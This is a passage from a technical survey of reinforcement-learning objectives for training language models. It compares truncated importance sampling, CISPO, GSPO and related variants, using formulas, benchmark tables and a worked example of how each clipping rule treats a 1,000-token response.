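Capping importance weights is a much older technique than reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues describe CISPO as truncated importance sampling combined with the ordinary policy gradient, and trace the truncation to a 2008 statistics paper by Edward Ionides.

*IMPALA* (2018) used weights capped at 1 to train game-playing agents on many machines at once, where the policy that collected the data always lagged behind the one being trained. On five tasks in a 3D environment, methods with capped weights did far better than a simpler numerical fix, especially when the system also reused old data. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020) writes IMPALA's policy loss as a capped ratio under a stop-gradient, multiplied by the log-probability and the advantage. This formula differs from CISPO's only in how it estimates the advantage.

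*LlamaRL* (2025), posted about two weeks before MiniMax's report, had already applied the same rule to language models. Its system for asynchronous training uses the update $\min(\rho, C)\,\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Caps between 2 and 10 generally worked well, and early ablations favored this one-sided limit over PPO's clip. The correction for stale data also stabilized training of 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which was sometimes unstable without it. The team argues that PPO's clip came from a trust-region problem that differs from asynchronous training, where the data is stale by design. MiniMax's contribution was therefore more the argument about rare reasoning words and the comparison with DAPO than the update rule.

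Developers also use truncation to correct the mismatch between the inference and training engines. Here the ratio compares the two engines' computations of the same policy. Lambert lists six open-source frameworks that use truncation this way, one with a cap of 2. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), large asynchronous systems use it to correct for both this mismatch and stale data. Khatri and colleagues' version of CISPO divides the training engine's current probability by the generating engine's old one, so a single cap covers both.

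In March 2025, three months before CISPO appeared, Le Roux and colleagues questioned whether truncated importance sampling should treat right and wrong answers the same way. Their method, TOPR, treats them differently and applies one weight to each whole answer. The table compares TOPR with related rules. In the table, $\rho$ is the token ratio for CISPO and the whole-answer ratio for every other rule.

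| Rule | Weight when rewarded | Weight when penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Training on right answers only | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE without correction | 1 | 1 |
| Full importance sampling | ρ | ρ |
| Truncated importance sampling, cap 1 | min(ρ, 1) | min(ρ, 1) |
| TOPR | 1 | min(ρ, 1) |
| CISPO | min(ρ, C) | min(ρ, C) |

For wrong answers, TOPR uses a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely, as CISPO does. For right answers, it drops the ratio. Le Roux and colleagues point out that if a good answer has become unlikely, importance sampling gives it a weight close to zero, and the model may take a long time to recover it. CISPO has the same weakness because its weight has no lower bound. A token from a correct answer whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value gets a weight of only 0.1.

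In tests on grade-school math with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, uncorrected REINFORCE got worse as the data grew stale, PPO stopped improving, and TOPR kept improving. These results support dropping PPO's mask when the data is very stale, but they are also evidence against treating positive and negative advantages alike. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) goes further and weights rewarded tokens by the reciprocal of the ratio. A rewarded token whose probability has doubled gets a weight of 1/2, whereas CISPO would give it a weight of 2.

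### Later versions and their caps

The cap alone did not keep M1's training stable. MiniMax first trained the model with answers of up to 40,000 tokens, then raised the limit in stages to 80,000. Late in each stage, the ends of long answers turned into garbled text. The team traced this to wrong answers, which grew longer faster than right ones and hit the length limit earlier, so large negative gradients accumulated in the later parts of the text. The team's fixes included stopping repetitive answers early, changing how the loss averages over answers and tokens, and lowering both the cap and the gradient-clipping threshold. The shrinking weight on penalized tokens evidently did not limit the updates enough when so many of those tokens fell in the same part of the text.

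MiniMax kept CISPO for its M2 series, which MiniMax (2026) described in May 2026. These models are built for long tasks that involve writing code, browsing and using other tools. The flagship has about 230 billion parameters, with 9.8 billion active per token. In the new report, MiniMax gives the range of the weight as 0 to $1+\varepsilon^{IS}_{\text{high}}$. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the lower limit has no effect, and this is the same one-sided cap as in M1. MiniMax says the zero lower limit allows training to strongly down-weight actions that have become improbable, and that the upper limit prevents excessively large policy updates. The upper limit does restrict how much one token can push the policy in one update, but it doesn't restrict how far the policy can move over a round.

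M2 did change the advantages, which in M1 were the same for every token in an answer. A token's advantage in M2 is the sum of the rewards that come after it, minus a baseline for the whole attempt. The rewards are for succeeding at the task, finishing quickly and avoiding errors such as malformed tool calls. CISPO can therefore make some tokens more likely and others less likely within one attempt, which should make the weights less important for deciding which tokens get credit.

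Other groups also adopted CISPO. Zhou and colleagues built it into RLAX as one of several interchangeable objectives. Khatri and colleagues chose it for their ScaleRL recipe after comparing it with DAPO and GSPO. Partly because of that choice, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used CISPO to represent GRPO-like methods in theorem proving in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, although the policy's entropy collapsed in that setting.

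These groups do not all use the same cap. Karaman and colleagues, noting that MiniMax had not released its value, set $\varepsilon^{IS}_{\text{high}}$ to 100, which they describe as effectively no clipping. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) set it to 0.01. In MiniMax's notation, these settings give caps of 101 and 1.01. A cap of 101 lets a rewarded token's weight keep growing as its probability grows, while a cap of 1.01 hardly lets the weight rise above that of an ordinary policy gradient.

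## GSPO: one ratio for the whole response

Clip-higher and CISPO both give each token its own ratio and differ only in what happens when that ratio grows too large. In July 2025 the Qwen team objected to using a separate ratio for each token and proposed Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which computes one ratio for the whole answer, gives every token that weight, and clips the answer as a unit.

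### The argument against token ratios

Importance sampling corrects an average by reweighting many samples from the old distribution, but each position in an answer has only one sampled token. Zheng and colleagues argue that a ratio based on one sample can't correct the next-token distribution and only adds noise to the gradient. In their account, the noise builds up over long answers, the clip makes it worse, and large models can collapse as a result. They found that a collapse was often permanent, even when they returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the clip bounds, the length limit or the prompts. They conclude that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does.

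The single-sample objection to the token ratio is weaker than it seems. A reweighted estimate is right on average even with one sample, and the noise can average out over the many tokens in a batch. The objection also applies to whole answers, since each is one draw from an enormous set of possible answers and a prompt typically gets only 8 or 16 of them. The main gap in the token ratio, as TRPO's theory describes, is that it corrects the choice of the next token but not how often the new policy reaches the text before it, or how it would continue afterwards.

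*Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this gap with two answers that share an opening and then diverge, one to a right result and the other to a wrong one. Suppose the old policy chose each ending half the time, and the new policy chooses the right one 60% of the time. The opening now leads to the right result more often, so an update should make it more likely. If the opening's probability hasn't changed, the full ratios of the two answers are 1.2 and 0.8. With advantages of +1 and −1, the average push on the opening is ½ × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.2. Under GRPO, the two pushes cancel because the opening's token ratios are the same for both answers. This is a sound argument for weighting by an answer's full ratio, but GSPO uses a different quantity.

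### The sequence ratio and its gradient

The full ratio, the product of all the token ratios, is too noisy to use directly, and answers of different lengths would need different clip bounds. GSPO therefore takes the root that corresponds to the length. For an answer of $T_i$ tokens, the sequence ratio is

$$s_i = \Big(\prod_t \rho_{i,t}\Big)^{1/T_i} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ln \rho_{i,t}\Big),$$

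the geometric mean of the token ratios. The objective has the same form as PPO's, with one term per answer:

$$\min\big(s_i \hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\big).$$

If the clip keeps the answer, its gradient is

$$s_i\,\hat A_i\,\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{token } t).$$

GRPO's gradient is the same except that each token's own ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ replaces $s_i$. At the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the two methods make the same update.

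Suppose a correct answer has four tokens, with ratios of 0.5, 1, 1.1 and 2. GRPO with an upper bound of 1.27 weights the first three tokens by their ratios and drops the fourth. GSPO takes the fourth root of the product of the ratios, which is 1.024, and either gives all four tokens that weight or drops them all. Qwen used bounds of 0.9997 and 1.0004, so GSPO would drop all four tokens here because 1.024 is above the upper bound.

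Because these bounds are so narrow, the sequence ratio has little effect as a weight. An answer inside them has a weight within 0.04% of 1. An answer outside them can also stay in the batch if its probability has moved in the opposite direction to its advantage, but an average over thousands of tokens is rarely far from 1. GSPO is therefore close to a plain policy gradient with a rule for discarding answers, and removing the weight while keeping the clip would probably change little.

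The equal weights also remove a restraint on penalized tokens. Once a token from a wrong answer has become a tenth as likely as it was, PPO drops it and CISPO gives it a tenth of the weight, but GSPO keeps pushing it down at full strength until the whole answer crosses the lower bound. The equal weights help when a token from a right answer has become less likely, because GSPO raises its probability at full strength while PPO and CISPO would give it a small weight.

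Zheng and colleagues also define a variant, GSPO-token, for tasks in which different parts of an answer should get different advantages, such as conversations with several turns. It uses the ratio

$$s_{i,t} = \text{sg}(s_i)\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token } t)}{\text{sg}(\pi_\theta(\text{token } t))},$$

where sg again holds a quantity fixed during differentiation. The fraction equals 1, so $s_{i,t}$ has the same value as $s_i$, but its gradient involves only token $t$. When all tokens share one advantage, GSPO-token is identical to GSPO. When they don't, the clip can drop one part of an answer and keep another, because it depends on the sign of each token's advantage.

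### How far an answer may move

GSPO's bound of 1.0004 limits the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response, while DAPO's 1.28 limits each token's ratio separately, so the smaller number doesn't make GSPO hundreds of times stricter. Raising GSPO's bounds to the power of the response's length in tokens gives the range it permits for the likelihood ratio of the complete response.

| Length in tokens | Lower bound on the change in likelihood | Upper bound |
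|---|---|---|
| 100 | × 0.97 | × 1.04 |
| 1,000 | × 0.74 | × 1.49 |
| 10,000 | × 0.05 | × 55 |

This limit on the complete answer is still far tighter than PPO's. Qwen's GRPO baseline clips each token's ratio above 1.27. If every token in a 1,000-token answer reached that bound, the answer would become about $10^{104}$ times as likely without any token losing its gradient. Real updates don't move every token the same way, so the comparison shows what the rules allow rather than what happens in training.

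GSPO can be much looser for a single token. If the other tokens keep their probabilities, the last column also gives the most that one token's probability can rise before the clip applies. A "wait" with a probability of 0.01 could reach only 0.0104 in a 100-token answer but 0.55 in a 10,000-token one. DAPO's bound stops it at 0.0128 regardless of length. Of the three changes to PPO's clip, only GSPO's makes the limit on a rare token depend on the length of the response.

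Rises and falls in token probabilities can also cancel out in the sequence ratio. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token answer falls from a probability of 0.9 to 0.001 and each of the other 999 rises by 0.7%. The sequence ratio is still about 1, although the distribution at one position has changed almost completely.

GSPO's clip has the other limitations of PPO's. It has no effect on the first update, it doesn't bring a response back once it has passed the bound, and it applies only to tokens that the old policy sampled.

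### An estimate of the average KL divergence

The sequence ratio has a closer connection to TRPO's constraint than the token ratio does. Its negative logarithm is

$$-\ln s_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token } t)}{\pi_\theta(\text{token } t)}.$$

The old policy sampled the tokens, so the expected value of each logarithm is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one at that position. Mao and colleagues give the same identity for the sum over an answer. For answers of a fixed length, $-\ln s_i$ is therefore a single-answer estimate of the average KL divergence per token. The practical version of TRPO limits this average, in the same direction, over many sampled texts.

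GSPO's lower bound of 0.9997 corresponds to an estimated divergence of 0.0003 per token. The upper bound works less well as a limit on divergence, because a sequence ratio above 1 gives a negative estimate and a KL divergence can't be negative. Such a ratio means only that the answer has become more likely, which is the intended effect of the update if the answer was right. Even the lower bound differs from TRPO's limit, because the clip there drops only wrong answers, while TRPO limits the divergence regardless of which answers are right.

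An estimate from a single answer is also noisy. In Mao and colleagues' training runs, which made four updates per round, the logarithm of the full ratio had a standard deviation of about $0.0304\sqrt{T}$ for answers of length $T$. The standard deviation of $\ln s_i$ is therefore $0.0304/\sqrt{T}$. That is 0.00096 for 1,000 tokens, about three times the lower clip width, and 0.0003 for 10,000 tokens, about equal to it. If Qwen's runs had a similar spread, whether GSPO dropped an answer would depend heavily on which tokens the sampler drew.

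GSPO's average can also hide a large change at one position, as the example of the token that fell to 0.001 shows, and GSPO has no separate limit on the largest change. Li and colleagues, who proposed discarding whole answers that leave the trust region, compared limits on the average and maximum KL divergence across positions when training Qwen3-8B-Base. They computed the divergence over the full vocabulary instead of estimating it from the sampled tokens. Either an average limit of 0.001 or a maximum of 0.05 at any position kept training stable by itself. When they doubled both limits, training failed with either one alone but worked with both together. They explain that the limit on the maximum catches outliers, while the limit on the average restrains accumulated drift.

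The average limit also doesn't bring GSPO near a guarantee. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at its positions, so 0.0003 per token adds up to 1.2 over 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues reduced the error bound to 8.2 in an example that assumed a divergence of 0.01 for the whole answer, about a hundredth as much.

Their work does support dropping whole answers. The surrogate's error accumulates along the text, so they argue that one token outside the trust region makes the whole answer unreliable evidence about the new policy. PPO removes that token's gradient but still trains on the text that follows it.

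### Training without routing replay

Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers. With the same compute and number of prompts, GSPO reached a higher training reward than GRPO and scored higher on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and the competitive programming site Codeforces. The GRPO baseline used tuned clipping bounds and routing replay, while GSPO ran without routing replay. Qwen has also used GSPO successfully in production to train its Qwen3 models.

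GSPO's clip dropped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO's, and adjusting the bounds didn't change this order of magnitude. GSPO still learned faster, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. This seems to conflict with MiniMax's argument for CISPO, that dropping gradients held training back. The two findings are compatible if it matters more which tokens the clip drops than how many. PPO's upper bound removes mostly rare tokens from answers it otherwise keeps, while GSPO removes rare and common tokens together.

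*SSPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern, with GSPO's clipped fraction often close to zero in its runs. Wider bounds could explain the difference. With an upper bound of 1.2 on the sequence ratio, a 1,000-token answer would have to become $10^{79}$ times as likely before clipping took effect.

Qwen's comparison uses one model and doesn't report variation between training runs. It also changes the weights and the clip together, so it can't establish which of them helped. A rule that discards many more answers also restrains the policy more, and that alone might have made training steadier.

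The strongest evidence for GSPO concerns the routing of tokens to experts. After each update, about 10% of the experts the model activated for the same answer differed from those the old policy had used. This made the token ratios fluctuate sharply, so GRPO needed routing replay, which stores the old policy's choice of experts and reuses it when computing the new probabilities. Both probabilities in the ratio then come from the same sub-networks. Replay takes extra memory and communication, and it may limit what the model can learn by preventing it from using its new routes.

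GSPO trained stably without replay. Zheng and colleagues explain that the likelihood of a whole answer doesn't fluctuate much, because the model remains a competent language model whichever experts it uses. GSPO's narrow bounds complicate this explanation, because a routing change that affects a single token can push the whole answer's ratio past them. Suppose the change raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 in a 1,000-token answer whose other tokens stay the same. The sequence ratio rises to 1.007, far above the upper bound of 1.0004, so GSPO discards the answer if it was right.

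If the answer in this example was wrong, PPO multiplies the token's gradient by 900, whereas GSPO multiplies it by 1.007. GSPO can therefore lose some training data to routing noise, but the noise can't produce a huge gradient through the ratio. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the variance of the full ratio with that of GSPO's geometric mean, assuming independent and normally distributed log ratios. With the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, the variance for a 10,000-token answer would be about 10,000 for the full ratio and about 0.0000001 for the geometric mean.

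Zheng and colleagues also expect GSPO to tolerate the smaller differences between the training and inference engines. If so, developers could use the inference engine's probabilities without recomputing them. They argue for this from intuition and don't support it with a training run.

### What taking the root costs

Normalizing the sequence ratio lowers its variance, but the result is no longer the correct importance weight for a whole answer. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the options. The token ratio is biased but has low variance, the full sequence ratio is unbiased but has high variance, and GSPO's normalized ratio reduces that variance but is biased again.

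The bias grows with length. *VESPO* (2026) shows that weighting answers by the root of the full ratio amounts to training on answers from a blend of the two policies:

$$Q(\text{answer}) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})^{\,1-1/T}\;\pi_\theta(\text{answer})^{\,1/T}.$$

For a 1,000-token response, the old policy has an exponent of 0.999 and the new policy has 0.001. As responses get longer, the blend approaches the old policy and the correction disappears.

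In Mao and colleagues' example of the shared opening, GSPO's length normalization removes almost all of the push on the opening. If both answers have 1,000 tokens, full ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 become sequence ratios of 1.0002 and 0.9998, and the average push falls from 0.2 to 0.0002. GRPO doesn't adjust for the opening having become more promising, and GSPO's adjustment is negligible in practice. Mao and colleagues favor whole-answer weights but say that the normalization undermines the weights' correctness.

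GSPO can also give answers of different lengths the same weight when it shouldn't. *ReSPO* (2026) considers two answers with the same average log ratio per token. If that average is 0.001, GSPO gives both a weight of 1.001, but the true weight is $e^{0.1} = 1.11$ for an answer of 100 tokens and $e^{10}$, about 22,000, for one of 10,000. *VESPO* and *ReSPO* instead start from the full ratio and apply the same damping function at every length.

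*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) defends the root as a principled choice by showing that $s_i$ equals the answer's perplexity under the old policy divided by its perplexity under the new one. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text, is $e$ raised to the average surprise per token. A sequence ratio of 1.0004 therefore means that the new policy's perplexity on the answer is 0.04% lower. This gives the clip a sensible interpretation, but the ratio still isn't a correction for stale data.

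*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) defends geometric means on more practical grounds, for a method that applies them to single reasoning steps. The error is bounded and stays small if the updates are small. With an average log ratio of 0.001, a 50-token step has a true weight of 1.051 and a normalized weight of 1.001, a reasonable difference to accept in exchange for less noise. But the bound depends on length, so the defense is much weaker for an answer of thousands of tokens.

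### Qwen's later case for token ratios

In July 2025 Zheng and colleagues called GRPO's token-level objective ill-posed. In December, in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues justified a token-level objective as a first-order approximation to the one they really want to maximize. The exact objective weights each answer's reward $R$ by the full ratio. Writing each token ratio as $1+\delta_t$ and neglecting products of the small $\delta_t$, the gradient is

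$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R\,\nabla_\theta \prod_t \rho_t\Big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R\,\nabla_\theta\Big(1+\sum_t \delta_t\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R\sum_t \rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{token } t)\Big].$$

The last step uses $\nabla_\theta \delta_t = \nabla_\theta \rho_t = \rho_t \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta$. The result is the plain policy gradient with each token weighted by its own ratio, a weighting the July paper had rejected. So a reward for the whole answer doesn't require a ratio for the whole answer, as long as the two policies are close. The December paper treats clipping and routing replay as ways to keep the approximation valid.

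To the same first-order approximation, GSPO's ratio $s_i$ is $1 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \delta_t$, and its gradient is the sum above divided by the answer's length. Near the old policy, GSPO's choice of ratio therefore does not change the direction in which an answer pushes the weights. GSPO's gradient differs from the one in the December paper because it is divided by length, as GRPO's is.

Zheng and colleagues tested that division on a mixture-of-experts model of the same size. They trained on 4,096 math problems, made one update per batch of 1,024 answers, and measured accuracy on 90 competition problems with 32 attempts each. Dividing each answer's gradient by its length kept training stable but lowered performance. They attribute the lower performance to the broken approximation, since the weighted sum no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward when a token in a 1,000-token answer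 counts ten times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer.

The finding counts against one component of GSPO but doesn't test the whole method. With one update per batch, the clip has no effect, and the division would have hurt GRPO just as much. The December paper kept PPO's token-level clip because it had worked decently, and left whole-answer clipping for future work.

It also returned to routing replay and distinguished two forms. Vanilla routing replay, or R2, reuses the experts that the training engine chose under the old policy. Rollout routing replay, or R3, reuses those that the inference engine chose while sampling, so it also removes routing differences between the engines. Both forms impose experts on the policy during training, so the update improves a slightly different model from the one that will run afterward. R2 avoids this distortion at the first update after sampling,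 when the experts it imposes are still the model's own choices. R3 brought no gain with one update per batch. R2 did better with two updates and R3 with four or eight, which would make sense if R3's distortion matters most when there is little staleness to correct.

### Corrections for length

Dividing by length affects how long a model learns to make its answers. Training changes the probability of each token more in a short answer than in a long one, so right answers push the model toward brevity and wrong answers push it toward length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that these effects roughly balance under GRPO but not under GSPO. GSPO drops many more tokens, and when the upper clip width is larger than the lower one, it drops more wrong answers than right ones. The right answers then dominate the update, and the model's answers get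 shorter.

When the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, its answers got shorter under GSPO but longer under GRPO. After the team added DAPO's math problems, which need longer reasoning, answers got longer under GSPO too.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length, which cancels the division. The gradient of a kept answer becomes $s_i \hat A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta$. Since $s_i$ is nearly 1, this is close to the sum that Zheng and colleagues derived in December. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the average score over four math benchmarks rose from 37.3% with GSPO to 41.3% with LUSPO. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the score rose from 76.7% to 83.6% on AIME 2024 and from 59.2% to 76.3% on AIME 2025, while the average answer grew from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens. Some of the gain may come from the longer answers alone, but GSPO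 still has a defect if it discourages long answers for reasons unrelated to the reward.

The clip introduces a different length bias, because short answers cross its bounds more often. The noise in the log of the full ratio grows with the square root of the length, while the range GSPO allows for it grows in proportion to the length. Given the spread that Mao and colleagues measured, about 72% of 1,000-token answers would fall outside Qwen's bounds, compared with 26% of 10,000-token answers. The clip would drop roughly half of those outside, since it acts only when the ratio has moved in the direction of the advantage.

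Mao and colleagues observed this decline with length in training. A fixed bound on the full ratio instead drops long answers more often. Their method, FSPO, limits the log of the full ratio to $0.03\sqrt{T}$, which allows a factor of 2.6 for 1,000 tokens and 20 for 10,000. The share of answers it dropped hardly varied with length. They also tried a fixed upper bound of 20 for all answers, which did no better than a narrow one, so leniency toward long answers alone doesn't explain FSPO's results.

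### Shifts inside a response

Other variants keep the geometric mean but take it over shorter pieces of the answer. Yang and colleagues split the answer at line breaks and compute one ratio for each piece. They want to avoid two failures of GSPO. A few extreme tokens can make it discard a long answer that is otherwise usable, and extreme tokens can escape the clip when the other tokens dilute them. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the shorter pieces raised the average score from 44.4% to 45.5%, and clip bounds that widen with entropy raised it to 46.7%. The evidence is modest because they scored one attempt per problem and reported each method's best checkpoint as measured on the test problems.

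Lai-Dang and Shin (2026), in *HISPO*, divide the response where the model's entropy peaks, on the theory that these peaks mark turning points in the reasoning. Their method scored above GSPO in a small test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, though they note this doesn't prove the divisions caused the gain. Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, clip the token ratio and the sequence ratio separately, then average them, giving the token ratio more weight where entropy is high.

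The problem is worse for agents, whose actions vary widely in length. If an agent makes a ten-token mouse click and then writes a 990-token script, the script gets 99% of the weight in the log of the sequence ratio, so whether the clip drops the click depends mostly on the script. *OS-Helix* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, replaces these length-based weights with weights set for each action.

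Cai and colleagues derive the exact weight for a token as the product of the ratios up to and including that token. Later tokens don't affect the weight because the token's advantage already accounts for them. Unlike the token ratio alone, the product corrects for how often the new policy would produce the preceding text. It is too noisy to use, so their method, TAPO, takes a geometric mean as GSPO does, but only over the text so far. Its clip bounds start at 0.2 for the first token and narrow to GSPO's 0.0003 and 0.0004 near the end. When they applied GSPO's narrow bounds at every position, entropy fell quickly and the score improved slowly. The geometric mean still removes most of the correction late in a long answer, so TAPO's theoretical advantage over GSPO is smaller than its derivation suggests.

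Each of these papers reports that its own method beats GSPO. Their comparisons of GSPO with GRPO may be more informative, because the teams had less reason to favor either baseline. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent, which are comparable only within a row because the teams used different tests.

| Tests by | Model | GRPO | GSPO | The team's variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 26.4 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
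| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.1 | 46.8 | 49.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.2 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| Min and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 39.7 | 39.3 | 44.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.0 | 43.6 | 45.6 |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.7 | 35.1 | 41.0 |

GSPO and GRPO are within two points of each other in five of the six rows. The exception is Cai and colleagues' test, which made eight updates per round and in which both methods eventually collapsed. All the models in the table are dense, so they lack the unstable routing that GSPO handles best. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Min and colleagues' method beat GRPO by 4.9 points and GSPO by 4.3, so GSPO was only 0.6 points ahead of GRPO.

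## How much each rule loosens the limit: one response worked through all of them

The example is one correct response of 1,000 tokens, examined partway through a round of updates. Three of its tokens have changed in probability since the old policy generated it.

| Token | Old probability | Current probability | Ratio | Mass moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.02 |
| "therefore" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
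| "equals" | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.19 |

The token probabilities at the other 997 positions have not changed, so those ratios are 1. The last column gives the change in the sampled token's probability, which is a lower bound on the total variation at that position. The numbers for "equals" come from an example by Qi and colleagues. The token became less likely even though this response is correct, because updates from other responses changed the model's shared weights.

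### The correct response under each rule

Each entry in the next table is the weight on the gradient of the token's log-probability, before multiplying by the advantage and any averaging over length. CISPO has a cap of 4, the lowest of the three values that Khatri and colleagues tried. GSPO appears twice, once with Qwen's published bounds of 0.9997 and 1.0004 and once with bounds ten times as wide, the scale that worked for Khatri and colleagues.

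| Rule | "wait" | "therefore" | "equals" | Each of the other 997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | dropped | dropped | 0.808 | 1 |
| Clip-higher, upper bound 1.28 | dropped | 1.25 | 0.808 | 1 |
| CISPO, cap 4 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.808 | 1 |
| GSPO, published bounds | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| GSPO, bounds ten times wider | 1.0011 | 1.0011 | 1.0011 | 1.0011 |

For GSPO, the three ratios multiply to 3.03, and the thousandth root of that is 1.0011. This is above the published upper bound of 1.0004, so GSPO discards the whole response. With the wider upper bound of 1.004, it keeps all of it.

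PPO drops only two of the thousand tokens, but they can matter more than their number suggests, because a token's push depends on its probability as well as its weight. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) multiplies the weight by one minus the token's probability to get the effect on the token's own logit. Under CISPO, the push is 3 × 0.97 = 2.91 for "wait", 0.31 for "therefore" and 0.16 for "equals". If the other 997 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, their pushes are 0.01 each, or about 10 together. So "wait" supplies about a fifth of the total under CISPO and nothing under PPO or clip-higher. With the wider GSPO bounds, its push is 0.97, a third of its push under CISPO.

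### A longer response

Suppose the response has 10,000 tokens and only the same three tokens have changed probability. PPO, clip-higher and CISPO treat each token as before. GSPO's sequence ratio falls to 1.0001, which is inside the published bounds, so GSPO keeps the response it discarded at 1,000 tokens. With the same three changes, GSPO keeps any response longer than about 2,770 tokens.

GSPO in effect limits the sum of a response's log ratios to the response's length times the clip width, so making the response ten times longer has the same effect here as making the bounds ten times wider. With the published upper bound, the limit is 0.4 for 1,000 tokens and 4 for 10,000. The three changes add up to 1.11, which is above the first limit but below the second.

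Falls offset rises in this sum, so a larger change in one token can bring a response back within the bounds. If "equals" had fallen to 0.39 instead of 0.80, the sequence ratio of the 1,000-token response would be 1.00039, which is within the published bounds.

### The same response with a wrong answer

If the advantage is negative instead and the probabilities are unchanged, every token stays in the update under every rule. PPO and clip-higher drop a penalized token only when its ratio is below 0.8, and the ratio for "equals" is 0.808. CISPO never drops tokens. Neither version of GSPO drops the response, because the sequence ratio is above 1.

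PPO, clip-higher and CISPO now give the same three weights: 3, 1.25 and 0.808. If the probability of "wait" had risen to 0.06, PPO and clip-higher would give it a weight of 6, while CISPO would cap the weight at 4. *Mind the Domain Gap* used a second clip for penalized tokens, which training software commonly includes, as Mao and colleagues note. Mao and colleagues set this clip to 3 for their GRPO baseline and switched it off for GSPO. At 3, "wait" is exactly on the limit, and GRPO would drop it if its ratio rose any further.

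The rules also differ a lot in how close a token is to being dropped. The next table gives the probability at which each rule stops pushing a token, assuming that only that token's probability changes.

| Rule | "wait", rising from 0.01 in a correct response | "equals", falling from 0.99 in a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012 | 0.792 |
| Clip-higher | 0.0128 | 0.792 |
| CISPO | no stopping point | no stopping point |
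| GSPO, published bounds, 1,000 tokens | 0.015 | 0.73 |
| GSPO, published bounds, 10,000 tokens | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| GSPO, bounds ten times wider, 1,000 tokens | 0.54 | 0.05 |

So GSPO limits a single token less tightly than PPO does, even in the setting where it discarded the whole response. It discarded the response because the ratio of 3 for "wait" was far beyond both methods' limits, and this also removed the other 999 tokens from the update.

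### The largest shift

The probability of "equals" changed by more than those of "wait" and "therefore" combined, but that change doesn't trigger any of the rules' limits. This does no harm in the correct response, because the update raises the probability of "equals" again. GSPO's published bounds do remove that upward push, but only because "wait" and "therefore" have risen. In the wrong response, the update lowers the probability of "equals" further, even though it is already 0.19 below where it started.

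*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) compares the same fall with a rise in probability from 0.00001 to 0.001. The rise has a ratio of 100 but changes the probability by only about 1/190 as much as the fall does.

One point in the ratio's favor is that likely tokens seldom move this far. With the other logits fixed, taking "equals" from 0.99 to 0.80 requires a change of 3.2 in its logit, against 1.1 for "wait". *What are Key Factors* derives that, for small updates, the spread of a token's ratio is proportional to one minus its probability, and its measurements come close to this. The ratio of a token at 0.99 should therefore vary about a hundredth as much as that of a token at 0.01, and a fall like that of "equals" would be an outlier in most batches. Only training runs can show how much damage a few such outliers can do.

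### Four answers for each rule

The four questions asked earlier about PPO's clip can now be put to all four rules.

| Question | PPO, ε = 0.2 | Clip-higher | CISPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens lose their gradient? | Rewarded above 1.2, penalized below 0.8 | Rewarded above 1.28, penalized below 0.8 | None | All tokens of a response whose average has passed a bound in the direction of its advantage |
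| How large can a token's weight get? | 1.2 if rewarded, unlimited if penalized | 1.28 if rewarded, unlimited if penalized | The cap, for both | 1.0004 if rewarded; no formal limit if penalized, but close to 1 in practice |
| How much mass can move at one position, if everything stays within the bounds? | 0.100 | 0.117 | No limit | No fixed limit; it depends on length and on the other tokens |
| How far apart are the policies in training? | Ratios above 4 on most of Wang and colleagues' control tasks | *DAPO* tracked entropy instead | In a test by Qi and colleagues, the gap between the engines grew until training collapsed | Zheng and colleagues tracked the share of clipped tokens instead |

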